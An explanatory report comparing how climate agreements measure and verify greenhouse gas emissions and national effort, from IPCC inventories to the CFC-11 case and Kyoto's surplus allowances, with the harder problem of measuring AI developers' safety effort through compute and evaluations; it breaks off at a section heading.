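# Measuring compliance: countable emissions and hard-to-measure AI safety effort

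## Why does sharing the burden of a global risk depend on measurement?

Climate change is a global risk, and many researchers and governments say the same of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI). In both cases the harm would cross borders, and so would the protection from any one country's or company's precautions. Countries have shared the work of limiting climate change through the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, which both rely on measuring tonnes of greenhouse gas. A government can add up its country's emissions, mostly from records of the fuel burned there, and outsiders can partly check the total. For AI, there are voluntary pledges, a few laws and many proposals for a treaty, but governments and developers have not agreed on a quantity to measure, so it is hard to tell who is keeping a promise to be careful.

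An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one whose action causes it. Carbon dioxide emissions are the usual example. Suppose that emitting a tonne does $100 of damage worldwide, that the emitting country suffers $2 of that damage, and that avoiding the tonne would cost the country $40. The world as a whole would gain $60 if the country avoided the tonne, but the country would lose $38, so it keeps emitting if it considers only its own interest.

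A country benefits when another avoids a tonne of emissions, whether or not it avoids any itself. This tempts countries to free-ride, which means enjoying the protection that others' costly effort provides while contributing less themselves. A stable climate invites free-riding because it is a public good, in the economists' sense used in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025). No country can be excluded from it, and one country's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others.

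Blomquist and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. The benefits of safety are public, so no company can capture them all, but the costs reduce the company's own profits. If a developer finishes training a model and holds it back for three months of further tests, it alone loses sales and falls behind its rivals. If the tests reveal a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, the fix also protects those rivals and people who will never use the product. Each company would therefore prefer that another one delay its release.

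The burden of waiting is open to dispute. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a newsletter essay from about 2023, put the dollar cost of AI safety measures at almost nothing compared with the trillions needed to rebuild the world's energy supply. That may well be true of dollars, but it leaves out time, which matters to AI companies because they are racing each other. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public and had to list the risks to investors. One, reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, is that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures. Another, reported in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, is that a serious incident at any frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the most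 capable level) could bring public backlash and regulation on all of them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will, on its own initiative, let outside assessors work inside the company, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

Refusing to slow down alone is closer to a fear that others will free-ride than to free-riding itself. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two apart, since in both cases the company does not slow down. A prospectus is weak evidence of a company's intentions, because companies write the risk section partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

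*Unmitigated* (2026) provides broader evidence on whether the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge AI risks at all. It found that 32% of the largest 100 acknowledged none, and it estimated that share at 62% for the largest 1,000. The companies that did mention risks mostly mentioned operational ones such as discrimination, and almost none mentioned those that experts judged most severe. Companies that experts held most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. The researchers point to weak incentives to consider harms that the public bears, which is the same externality. That explanation fits the findings, but companies may leave a risk out of an annual report for more ordinary reasons, and leaving it out does not necessarily mean they are careless about it.

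Agreements deal with free-riding by making effort conditional, so that each party does its share only if the others do theirs. This requires terms that every party interprets in the same way, because otherwise they can't agree on what a fair share is. It also requires a way to check who has done their share. Without one, parties that do too little can't be told apart from those that comply, and honest parties get no credit because they can't prove they complied.

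### Input, activity, output and outcome

Suppose the delivery firms in a town agree to share the work of making its roads safer. They could count several things.

The easiest to measure is input, which here is what each firm spends on new brakes and driving lessons. It appears in the accounts, but a firm can spend a lot on bad brakes. Activity is what the firm does with the money, such as the number of brake checks it carries out each month or the hours of lessons it gives. A high count guarantees little, because a mechanic can rush the checks. Output is what the activity yields, such as the number of vans that stop within a set distance in a test or the number of drivers who pass an exam. Outcome is the harm that follows or is avoided, measured here by the number of people hurt in the town or by crashes per million miles driven by a firm's vans.

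Crash counts are close to what the town cares about, but the crash rate has problems as a measure. A small firm can go a year without a crash through luck, and the figures show that a firm was careless only after somebody has been hurt. Calculating the rate also requires knowing the mileage. Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* treats driving as an exception among the uses of AI because regulators can work out crashes per million miles and compare companies. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), nobody keeps a register of how many exist, and nobody has settled whether to divide the number of cases by files made, people exposed or something else. A rise in reported cases might mean more harm or only better detection.

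Counting AI catastrophes cannot show which developers are complying. The count is zero for careful and reckless developers alike, and by the time it rose, it would be too late to act on it. Second Thoughts points to a related problem for morale, because success would mean one more year in which nothing happened, which is hard to celebrate or even notice.

Anyone drafting an AI agreement therefore has to use a proxy, something measured in place of the quantity that matters. The proxy could be an input, such as safety effort, meaning the money, staff, compute and delay that a developer accepts to lower the chance that its AI causes a catastrophe. It could also be an activity, such as running safety tests, or an output, such as a model that reliably refuses to help somebody make a biological weapon. Climate negotiators also use a proxy, tonnes of carbon dioxide, for warming, but theirs is unusually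 good because physics links emissions to warming in the same way whoever emits them.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Having something to count does not by itself make anyone comply. Monitoring means gathering information about what the parties to an agreement are doing. In the town, the firms might send their mileage and crash logs to a common office every quarter. Verification means checking a party's own report against evidence that the party does not control, so the office would compare the logs with police records. Enforcement means penalizing a breach, for example with a fine or the loss of a licence. Without enforcement, firms might keep cheating even if the town knew exactly which ones were doing it.

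The Paris Agreement obliges its more than 190 parties to submit stronger and stronger targets but not to meet them, and it leaves the rest to political pressure. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* reports scholars' complaint that countries can therefore promise little and free-ride, and that governments hesitate to shame one another for fear of drawing attention to their own record. Such pressure is still better than none, but it works only with figures that other governments believe.

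The AI pledges of 2026 have a similar gap, and less in them can be counted. On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for strong internal controls and outside auditors. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The companies later accepted deadlines. *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, from the Romanian agency Mediafax, cites Reuters and gives 31 December 2026 for hiring the auditor and 31 January 2027 for a committee of independent board members to review compliance. These steps are a form of monitoring, but whether they also amount to verification depends on what the auditor, whom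 the company itself hires, can see beyond what the company chooses to show.

A second pledge, the Paris call for AI safety and security, followed in November from a group of governments and AI companies. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* reports that the companies promised to permit some independent testing and to give early warning of trouble, and that the signatories said they would work towards a standard format for comparing the risk assessments of different models. The format may turn out to be the useful part, since it is a first step towards comparable figures. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. Another weakness is that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, according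 to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, yet they will still benefit from whatever protection the signatories' effort yields.

### Is there anything in AI to count?

The two main candidates for measurement are compute (computing power) and test results. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform in training a model. It is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single step such as multiplying two numbers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) identifies 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as the level at which a training run has come to attract extra scrutiny, and notes that only a few companies could manage such runs, once or twice a year each. Later fine-tuning can make a model much more capable, but *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting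 the main training run and leaving out fine-tuning, because regulators could not practicably measure again after every adjustment. Evaluations test what a model can do, or how it behaves, under set conditions. For example, an evaluation might test whether a model can break into a protected computer network, or whether it stops halfway through a task when told to.

Some writers doubt that AI risk can be measured in a common unit. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong Ting (2025) of Tsinghua University argues that nuclear weapons have blast yield and radiation, and climate change has measurable indicators, while AI is "a blank canvas". People cannot convince one another whether the greatest danger is mass unemployment, algorithmic discrimination or a takeover by superintelligent machines. Dong also describes a greater difficulty for negotiators. Because the definition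 of the risk is unsettled, interested parties try to define it to their own advantage. Governments stress the dangers that suit their industries, and companies pick the safety benchmarks on which they do well.

*Second Thoughts* had drawn the same contrast, saying that global warming is objectively measurable "unlike AI capabilities and (especially) risks". The claim about capabilities is less true now, because developers and institutes run far more tests than they did in 2023. But *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likens the field to the Wild West, because its practices differ so much that nobody can compare most of the results.

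Joel Christoph, listed on the World Economic Forum's author page as a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, takes the opposite view in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026). The European Union's carbon market opened in 2005, and the emissions it covers have since fallen by roughly 47%. Christoph argues that it worked because regulators could measure what they were regulating, and that AI has "an even better measuring stick" in compute. Data centres meter it, log it and bill for it, and cloud companies, which rent out computers, already track use to the GPU-hour, one hour's work by one AI chip. He concludes that a regulator could cap compute and sell permits for it. Two other publications give some support to the narrower claim that compute is a useful measure. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technologies,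 calls compute a "measurable and quantifiable bottleneck", and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* ranks compute thresholds among the best options available for identifying models that may be dangerous.

The two sides are largely talking about different quantities. Dong means the harm, Christoph means something a regulator can meter, and each could be right about the quantity they mean. With carbon, the quantity a regulator meters is also the one that does the damage. Christoph concedes that this is not true of compute ("Compute is not harm"), and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that training compute is a proxy for what a model can do, which is in turn an imperfect proxy for how dangerous it is. Compute also measures the size of what a developer is building, not how carefully the developer builds it. Christoph would account for care through independent evaluations,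 which would raise or lower the number of permits each developer needs, so his scheme depends on the kind of test whose results are hard to compare.

Palacio (2026), in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, takes a position between them. She wants the climate treaty's flexible commitments and reliable measurement, but she thinks AI's output is hard to verify and political trust is weak, and she would add testing and limits modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. Christoph answers doubts about measurement by pointing to experience with bank regulation. Banks game the rules that make them hold more capital against riskier loans, he notes, and regulators face the same trade-offs there, but he thinks imperfect pricing still works better than none. Dong would stop looking for a single framework because there is no agreed definition, and would let different systems of governance compete and learn from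 one another.

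## How are greenhouse gas emissions measured, reported and checked?

Governments calculate most of their greenhouse gas emissions and measure very few of them directly. They publish the results in an emissions inventory, a country's yearly account of its greenhouse gases, and most of its lines come from the same multiplication. The compiler takes activity data, which record how much of something happened (coal burned, cement made, cattle kept), and multiplies them by an emission factor, the amount of gas that each unit of the activity releases:

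emissions = activity data × emission factor

### A million tonnes of coal

Suppose that a country's power stations burn 1 million tonnes of bituminous coal, the common black kind, in a year. If the country has no figures of its own, it can use the default values that Garg, Kainou and Pulles (2006), in *2006 IPCC Guidelines for National Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, compiled for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on climate. A tonne of this coal yields 25.8 gigajoules (GJ) of heat, and each gigajoule comes with 94.6 kg of carbon dioxide:

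1,000,000 t × 25.8 GJ/t × 94.6 kg/GJ ≈ 2.44 billion kg, or 2.44 million tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub>

The carbon dioxide weighs more than the coal because each carbon atom picks up two oxygen atoms from the air. The coal contains 25.8 kg of carbon per gigajoule (the same number as its heat content, by coincidence). Multiplying that by 44/12, the weight of a carbon dioxide molecule relative to a carbon atom, gives 94.6 kg of carbon dioxide per gigajoule.

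The calculation works well for carbon dioxide because 99 to 100% of the carbon in a fuel burns, so an old boiler and a new one release about the same amount from the same tonne of coal. Methane and nitrous oxide emissions depend on the equipment and how well it is maintained, so averages for them are much less reliable. Garg and colleagues advise that continuous measurement in the chimney is generally not worth its cost if carbon dioxide is the only gas of interest.

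The default values are uncertain. The handbook's 95% range for the heat in a tonne of bituminous coal is 19.9 to 30.5 GJ, or from 23% below the default to 18% above it. The range for carbon dioxide per gigajoule of heat is only about 5% either way, so a country that records the heat content of its coal gets a much more accurate figure than one that knows only the tonnage. The suggested allowance for errors in national fuel statistics is also 5%, and the two errors combine to about 7% if they are independent.

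Default emission factors can be far off. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2015), in *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production in China*, found that the emission factors of Chinese coal were on average 40% lower than the IPCC defaults. They also found that China had used about 10% more energy than its statistics showed. These errors partly offset each other, and their estimate of China's 2013 emissions was 14% lower than those of other well-known inventories.

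The IPCC sorts methods for estimating emissions into three tiers. Tier 1 uses default emission factors, Tier 2 uses a country's own factors, and Tier 3 uses detailed models or measurements at individual plants. For carbon dioxide from fuel, Tier 1 is often good enough.

Compilers can also calculate the total using what the IPCC calls the reference approach. They add up the fuel a country produced and imported, then subtract exports and additions to stocks. Carbon that entered the economy and did not end up in a stockpile, in ash or in a product such as plastic must have gone into the air. A government that wanted to hide coal use would therefore have to falsify its mining and trade figures as well as its power station records, and its trading partners keep their own customs records. Garg and colleagues warn that supply and demand figures come from different sources and rarely match, so a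 reported difference of exactly zero is suspicious.

Some conventions determine where emissions are counted. Emissions from petrol count in the country where the driver buys it, even if the driver burns it across the border. Carbon dioxide from burning wood is left out of the energy total because the accounts for forests and land already cover it. Countries report emissions from fuel for international flights and shipping separately from their national totals, so no country is responsible for them.

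### Putting other gases into one unit

An agreement that covers several gases needs a way to convert them to a common unit. The usual measure is the global warming potential, the warming effect of a kilogram of a gas over a set period divided by that of a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Countries negotiated the Paris Agreement under a 1992 treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). The agreement's reporting rules, UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018), require every party to use the 100-year values from the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report. Those values are 28 for methane, 265 for nitrous oxide and 23,500 for sulphur hexafluoride, an insulating gas in electrical equipment. So a country that emits 1 million tonnes of methane reports 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

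The 100-year period is a convention. Methane traps a lot of heat but breaks down in roughly a decade, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries, so a shorter period gives methane a higher value. Over 20 years, its value in the same IPCC report is 84. Scientists have argued about the choice for decades, and no period is correct for every purpose. For comparing countries, using the same period matters more than which one they use.

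### Reporting and review under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement's transparency framework asks each party for a biennial transparency report containing its greenhouse gas inventory and the information needed to track progress towards its own target. The inventory must cover seven gases or groups of gases from energy, industry, agriculture, land use and waste, for every year from 1990 up to no more than two years before submission. Developing countries that judge that they need flexibility can report three gases, start the yearly series in 2020 and end it three years before submission.

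UNFCCC rules also require countries to estimate their uncertainty and explain what they have left out. A country may skip a source as insignificant only if it likely emits less than 0.05% of the national total or 500,000 tonnes, whichever is lower, and all skipped sources together must stay below 0.1% of the national total. If a country changes a method, it has to recalculate earlier years so that the change is not mistaken for a rise or fall in emissions.

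A team of outside experts then reviews the report. Governments and international organisations nominate the experts, who must pass a training programme. Two lead reviewers, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, direct each team. The reviewers send preliminary questions at least four weeks before a review week, during which they work in the country, at a central location or remotely. A first report normally calls for a visit, which the country must consent to. The team drafts its findings within two months, and the country then has a month to comment, or three if it is a developing country that needs the time. The process should take no more than a year, and the secretariat publishes the result.

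Reviewers issue "recommendations" where a country has missed a binding requirement and "encouragements" where it has missed an optional one. They may not make political judgments, or assess whether a country's target and domestic policies are adequate or whether a developed country gives enough support. They also may not question a developing country's claim to flexibility. The rules describe the review as "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive".

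Reviews only partly verify a country's emissions. Reviewers can catch an inventory that uses the wrong method, omits a source or contradicts itself, and they can ask for more data. But most of what they read comes from the country under review, and the rules give them no right to enter a mine or a power station uninvited. A country could pass with a consistent report based on inaccurate fuel statistics, unless somebody compared it with independent evidence.

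After the review, other governments can send the country written questions and discuss its answers in a public session. These sessions began in June 2025 with three countries (Andorra, Guyana and Panama). A year later, 37 took part, according to UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026).

### Who was reporting in late 2026

The first reports were due by the end of 2024. Transparency Partnership's *Transparency Outlook* counted 130 reports, 88 of them from developing countries, and 50 reviews carried out during 2025. More than 60 parties had not reported, but most of them are not in breach, because the least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion. In mid-2026, the compliance committee found that 14 parties still owed mandatory reports or information and 45 had not yet communicated their new targets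 (UNFCCC, *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee*, 2026). The second round of reports is due by 31 December 2026.

Expert reviews lag behind the reports that countries submit. By 31 May 2026, developing countries and others outside Annex I, the convention's list of industrialised states, had submitted 91 biennial reports, according to a technical paper, UNFCCC (2026). In the twelve months before that date, the secretariat published 16 expert reviews for this group.

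Annex I countries also submit an inventory every year, as most have done for decades. UNFCCC's *National Inventory Submissions 2026* (2026) lists dated submissions from 42 parties, counting the European Union as one, but none from the United States. Thirty-eight had arrived by 15 April, and Russia's arrived in late June.

The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, the date announced a year before in its formal notice, United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). It gave notice of leaving the convention itself on 27 February 2026, and United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) puts the effective date at 27 February 2027. Until then it remains a party and must still compile an inventory. No other country had followed by the time of the November 2026 climate summit in Antalya. Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026) quotes the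 president of the previous summit as saying that nobody else had left the agreement or asked to leave the convention.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already stopped publishing the US greenhouse gas inventory in 2025, for the first time since 1997. According to E&E News' *EPA stopped tracking emissions so this university stepped in*, the agency never explained why. In April 2026 the University of Maryland published a replacement that uses the EPA's methods. In it, *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States*, Desai, Camobreco and colleagues (2026) put gross emissions in 2024 at 6,205 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, almost the same as in 2023. They note that it is not an official submission.

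If a government stops reporting its emissions, others can still estimate them. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme estimated that US emissions had risen by 133 million tonnes in 2025. That was 70% of the growth among countries whose emissions rose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). But such estimates still depend on data about fuel and industry, and some of the American data may no longer be collected. The EPA has proposed permanently ending the requirement for facilities in 46 categories to report their emissions. While it decides, it has moved the deadline for their 2025 figures from March to 30 October 2026, according to EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026).

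### Estimating emissions from the air

Outsiders can also estimate a country's emissions without its accounts, by measuring the gas in the air. A measuring station records the gas's concentration, and a computer model of the winds traces where the air has been. Suppose that, according to the model, emissions of 1,000 tonnes a year from a province would raise the station's reading by 2 parts per trillion whenever the wind blows from there. If the readings on those days are 10 parts per trillion above the background, the province probably emits about 5,000 tonnes a year.

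With many regions and thousands of readings, the calculation becomes a set of equations, y = Hx, where y lists how far each reading is above background, x lists each region's unknown emissions, and H contains the wind model's estimate of how much each region affects each reading. Scientists call solving for x an atmospheric inversion because it works backwards from concentrations to emissions. The readings are rarely enough to determine every region's emissions, so scientists start from a first guess and change it only as far as the readings justify. The result therefore contains some error from the guess and some from the wind model.

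Stations can miss emissions from a factory that is far away or usually downwind of them. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* used measurements from two sites in Zhejiang province to trace the solvent carbon tetrachloride. Simulating the winds backwards in time showed that these sites were more sensitive to emissions from the surrounding provinces than Gosan, a long-running station in South Korea.

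Satellites cover places that stations miss. Greenhouse gases absorb particular wavelengths of infrared light, so scientists can measure reflected sunlight from orbit and calculate how much gas it passed through. *Quantifying CO2 emissions from individual power plants from space* (Nassar, Hill and colleagues, 2017) used NASA's OCO-2 satellite to estimate the emissions of single coal-fired power stations. For American plants with reliable records, the estimates came within 1 to 17% of the reported daily figure. The method worked only on the few days when the satellite passed close by, the sky was clear and the wind was steady. Satellites can also photograph data centres, but a data centre gives off no plume that shows what its chips are computing.

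Carbon dioxide is harder to trace to a country than to a chimney because plants and soils take up and release far more of it each year than people emit. Fossil carbon has lost all its radioactive carbon-14, which helps scientists tell it apart from natural carbon, but laboratories have to analyse air samples to detect the difference. Inversions, which estimate emissions from measurements of gases in the air, are most useful for industrial gases with few or no natural sources.

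### The CFC-11 case

Manufacturers used CFC-11, one of these gases, in refrigeration and to make insulating foam until scientists found that it destroys the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries agreed to end production of CFC-11 by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, which lasts about fifty years in the atmosphere, so scientists expected its concentration to decline slowly and steadily.

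Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, showed that the concentration of CFC-11 fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, and that the decline then slowed by about half. The slowdown could have had an innocent cause, such as faster leaks from old products or a change in the high-altitude winds that carry the gas to where sunlight destroys it. But the gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by 50%, which pointed to new emissions in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to arrive together with other industrial chemicals. The team estimated that emissions had risen by about 25%, or 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. More detailed simulations suggested that shifting winds could account for up to half of that increase. The evidence pointed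 to eastern Asia, but the team could not name a country.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, narrowed down the source using readings from Gosan and from Hateruma, a Japanese island. They found that eastern mainland China emitted about 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which explained at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. They saw no significant increase in other regions where they had data, but large parts of the world had no station close enough to detect one, so the source of the rest of the global rise is uncertain.

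The increase was also more than old foam could plausibly leak, which suggested new production. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that eighteen companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam. The Chinese government tightened its inspections, and the emissions fell. Park, Western and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, estimated that the region emitted 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes a year less than in 2014–2017.

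The 13,000 tonnes were equivalent to roughly 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, since CFC-11 has a warming potential of 4,660. No government had reported them, and scientists in other countries found them without anyone's permission. But finding them took about five years, and it helped that almost no new production was legal and that two stations happened to be downwind.

Estimates agree less well where some use is legal and old stocks are large. HCFC-141b is a foam-making gas used as a substitute for CFC-11. According to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, air measurements showed China's emissions falling from about 24,000 tonnes in 2011 to 15,000 in 2017. Calculations based on products and their disposal instead projected a peak of 26,000 tonnes in 2018, or of 31,000 to 35,000 in the mid-2020s. A second set of air measurements also showed a decline, but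 from a lower peak. This agreement is some reason to trust the measurements over the projections, although the level of emissions is still unsettled.

### Where measurement is weak

Methane from oil and gas is the clearest weak point in accounts of energy emissions. Carbon dioxide from burning gas can be calculated from the amount burned, but methane escapes through stuck valves, faulty tanks and flares that have gone out. An inventory that multiplies the number of wells by an average leak rate can easily miss the few sites that leak enormously. *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues, 2018) combined ground measurements with aircraft checks and estimated that 13 million tonnes leak each year. That is 2.3% of the gas produced, and about 60% more than the EPA's inventory.

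Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues (2024), in *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements*, surveyed six American regions and found that methane emissions averaged about 3% of natural gas production, roughly three times what the government's inventory implied. The rate ranged from under 1% in one region to nearly 10% in another, so no single emission factor would fit all six. Worldwide, the International Energy Agency's *Global Methane Tracker 2025* put the energy sector's methane emissions about 80% above the total that governments report. The agency's figure is an estimate, but the American surveys also found more methane than official figures showed.

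Leaks of this size can change the ranking of fuels. On the IPCC defaults, natural gas releases 56.1 kg of carbon dioxide per gigajoule against 94.6 for coal, a saving of 38.5 kg. A gigajoule takes about 20.8 kg of gas. If 6.6% of that amount leaks, or 1.4 kg, the methane cancels the saving on the 100-year scale. On the 20-year scale 2.2% is enough, about the leak rate that Alvarez and colleagues found. (This treats gas as pure methane, and it leaves out the methane from coal mines and the higher efficiency of gas power stations, both of which favour gas.)

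Satellites are improving emissions measurement, particularly for methane, because plumes from large methane leaks are easier to see than most carbon dioxide plumes. But satellite coverage is easily lost. MethaneSAT, which the Environmental Defense Fund built to measure whole oil and gas regions, went into orbit in March 2024, and its operators lost contact with it in June 2025.

Land use has the largest gap in tonnes. *Critical adjustment of land mitigation pathways for assessing countries' climate progress* (Grassi, Stehfest and colleagues, 2021) compared countries' inventories with the models scientists use to plan emission cuts. The inventories showed about 5.5 billion tonnes less net carbon dioxide a year from land, not far short of all US emissions. Most of the gap comes from different definitions. Governments usually count all the carbon absorbed by land they call managed, including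 the extra tree growth caused by more carbon dioxide in the air. The models count only the direct effects of human action, such as felling or replanting.

Both definitions can be used honestly, but the wider one credits a heavily forested country for tree growth it did little to cause, so a falling total doesn't necessarily reflect effort. Desai and colleagues estimate that American land absorbed 906.5 million tonnes in 2024, 14.6% of gross emissions. Countries can also treat emissions from wildfires on managed land separately as natural disturbances, as long as they explain how and state whether the national total includes them.

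Figures for past years change too. The Los Angeles Times reported that the UN Environment Programme attributed part of its gloomier 2026 forecast to revised estimates of historical emissions. If a target is a percentage cut from a base year, a constant percentage error matters little because it affects both years equally. A country that always counts 5% too little carbon dioxide from coal still gets the percentage cut in those emissions right. Emissions from methane leaks and forest fires vary from year to year, and so do the errors in estimating them, which can hide a real cut or show one that didn't happen.

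## Does the climate regime measure effort, or only emissions?

Even an accurate emissions inventory does not measure how hard a country tried, because emissions can fall without any effort and rise despite a serious one. A fair share of the burden depends on what a country gave up to achieve its result. Aldy and Pizer (2016), in *Alternative Metrics for Comparing Domestic Climate Change Mitigation Efforts*, define effort as a deliberate departure from what a country would otherwise have done, made to reduce emissions. Measuring effort in this sense means comparing the actual emissions in an inventory with an estimate of what they would have been otherwise, because nobody can observe that baseline.

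### The surplus in Russia and Ukraine

The Kyoto Protocol gave each participating developed or formerly communist country an emissions allowance for 2008 to 2012, set as a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. A country that emitted less than its allowance could sell the unused part to one that emitted more than its own. Russia and Ukraine promised only to keep their emissions at the 1990 level. By the time negotiators met in 1997, the collapse of Soviet industry had cut both countries' emissions far below that level.

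Russia had an allowance of 16.62 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for the five years and emitted 11.19 billion, according to UNFCCC's *Final compilation and accounting report for the Russian Federation* (2016). Ukraine had an allowance of 4.60 billion tonnes and emitted 2.00 billion, according to UNFCCC's *Final compilation and accounting report for Ukraine* (2017). Together they had about 8 billion tonnes to spare, more than a year of US emissions. Poland was the other large holder of surplus allowances. Global Issues' *Carbon Trading Scheme Close to Collapse* (2012) reported that analysts at Thomson Reuters Point Carbon estimated the surplus of all Kyoto countries at 13.1 billion tonnes.

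The surplus was expected. Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor (2001), in *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations*, compared the two countries' targets with six scenarios for the energy system and found a surplus in every one, even those with rapid growth and heavy use of coal. Their central scenario implied a surplus of about 4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The actual surplus was twice that, partly because it also covers other gases. Critics called it "hot air" because it represented only cuts that would have happened anyway. Morel and Shishlov (2014), in *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*, write that the negotiators also knew about the surplus and expected the United States, which never ratified the treaty, to buy much of it.

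Hot air makes Kyoto's overall record look much better than it was. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that the participating countries beat their collective target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, of which hot air accounted for 2.2 billion. An earlier report by Morel and Shishlov recalculated the target as if cuts made before 1997 did not count. This raised the promised cut from 4% to 22.5%, and the countries would have missed it by only 32 million tonnes, before any credit for forests or projects abroad. The remaining countries therefore did roughly what the treaty required, but it required little, and the financial crisis helped them. Emissions in developed countries fell by 1.5 billion tonnes a year between 2007 and 2009, about two-thirds of the amount of hot air.

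The same thing happened worldwide in 2020, when Covid-19 lockdowns grounded aircraft and emptied roads. Carbon dioxide emissions fell sharply and mostly recovered the next year. A country with a 2020 target benefited from that drop whether or not it had a climate policy.

### Choosing what to compare with

The great advantage of a past base year is that no government can go back and raise its emissions to make a later cut look bigger. But the choice of year matters a lot. Aldy and Pizer compared changes in all greenhouse gases up to 2012 from both 1990 and 1997, which they consider equally plausible base years because very few countries had serious climate policies before 1997.

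| | Change since 1990 | Change since 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +5% | −5% |
| European Union | −19% | −14% |
| Japan | +13% | +4% |
| Russia | −32% | +12% |
| China | +230% | +149% |

Judged from 1990, Russia looks like the world leader in fighting climate change. Judged from 1997, its emissions rose while American emissions fell.

An old base year can also let a country's emissions grow even though it has promised a cut. For the second Kyoto period, 2013 to 2020, Ukraine offered to cut its emissions to 24% below their base-year level. Morel and Shishlov calculated that this would have let its emissions rise 81% above their 2008–2010 level. Other governments had learned from the first period, and the rules they adopted in Doha in 2012 limited each country's usable allowances to its average emissions in 2008–2010.

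Some countries instead set targets against a business-as-usual baseline, an estimate of what they would emit if they adopted no new climate policy. Brazil, Indonesia, South Korea and South Africa all chose such targets after the Copenhagen summit of 2009. In principle, such a target comes closer to measuring effort than one set against a base year, because the baseline allows for growth. But a government can raise its baseline by making an optimistic economic forecast.

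Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year and promises that in ten years it will emit 20% less than it would under business as usual. If it honestly forecasts 150 million tonnes under business as usual, its limit is 120 million. If it assumes faster growth and forecasts 190 million, its limit is 152 million, which it can expect to meet without any effort.

It is hard to catch a government doing this, because honest forecasts also go wrong. Aldy and Pizer compared a forecast published in 2000 with actual emissions in 2010 and found large errors for countries that had no significant climate policy, so effort could not explain the errors. A reviewer could later redo the forecast using actual growth, but would still need a model to subtract the effect of the country's policies. An AI developer's claim to have delayed a release raises the same difficulty, because outsiders do not know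 when it would otherwise have released the model.

People who set a baseline may make it too generous if they gain from doing so, as happened in one part of the Kyoto system. Under Joint Implementation, a country could host a project that cut emissions and sell the cut to another country as credits. The credits equaled the baseline minus the project's emissions, and the host had to convert one of its own allowances into each credit. Morel and Shishlov describe how two countries treated the same kind of project, which removed nitrous oxide from the waste gas of nitric acid plants. France set strict baselines because it had few allowances to spare, and every credit issued without a real cut would have used up one it needed. Ukraine had billions of allowances it would never use and set the loosest baselines possible. Outside checks were also rare, and BusinessGreen's *Kyoto protocol's carbon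 credit scheme 'increased emissions by 600m tonnes'* reports that in about 97% of projects the states only had to verify the reductions between themselves.

### Three ways to compare effort

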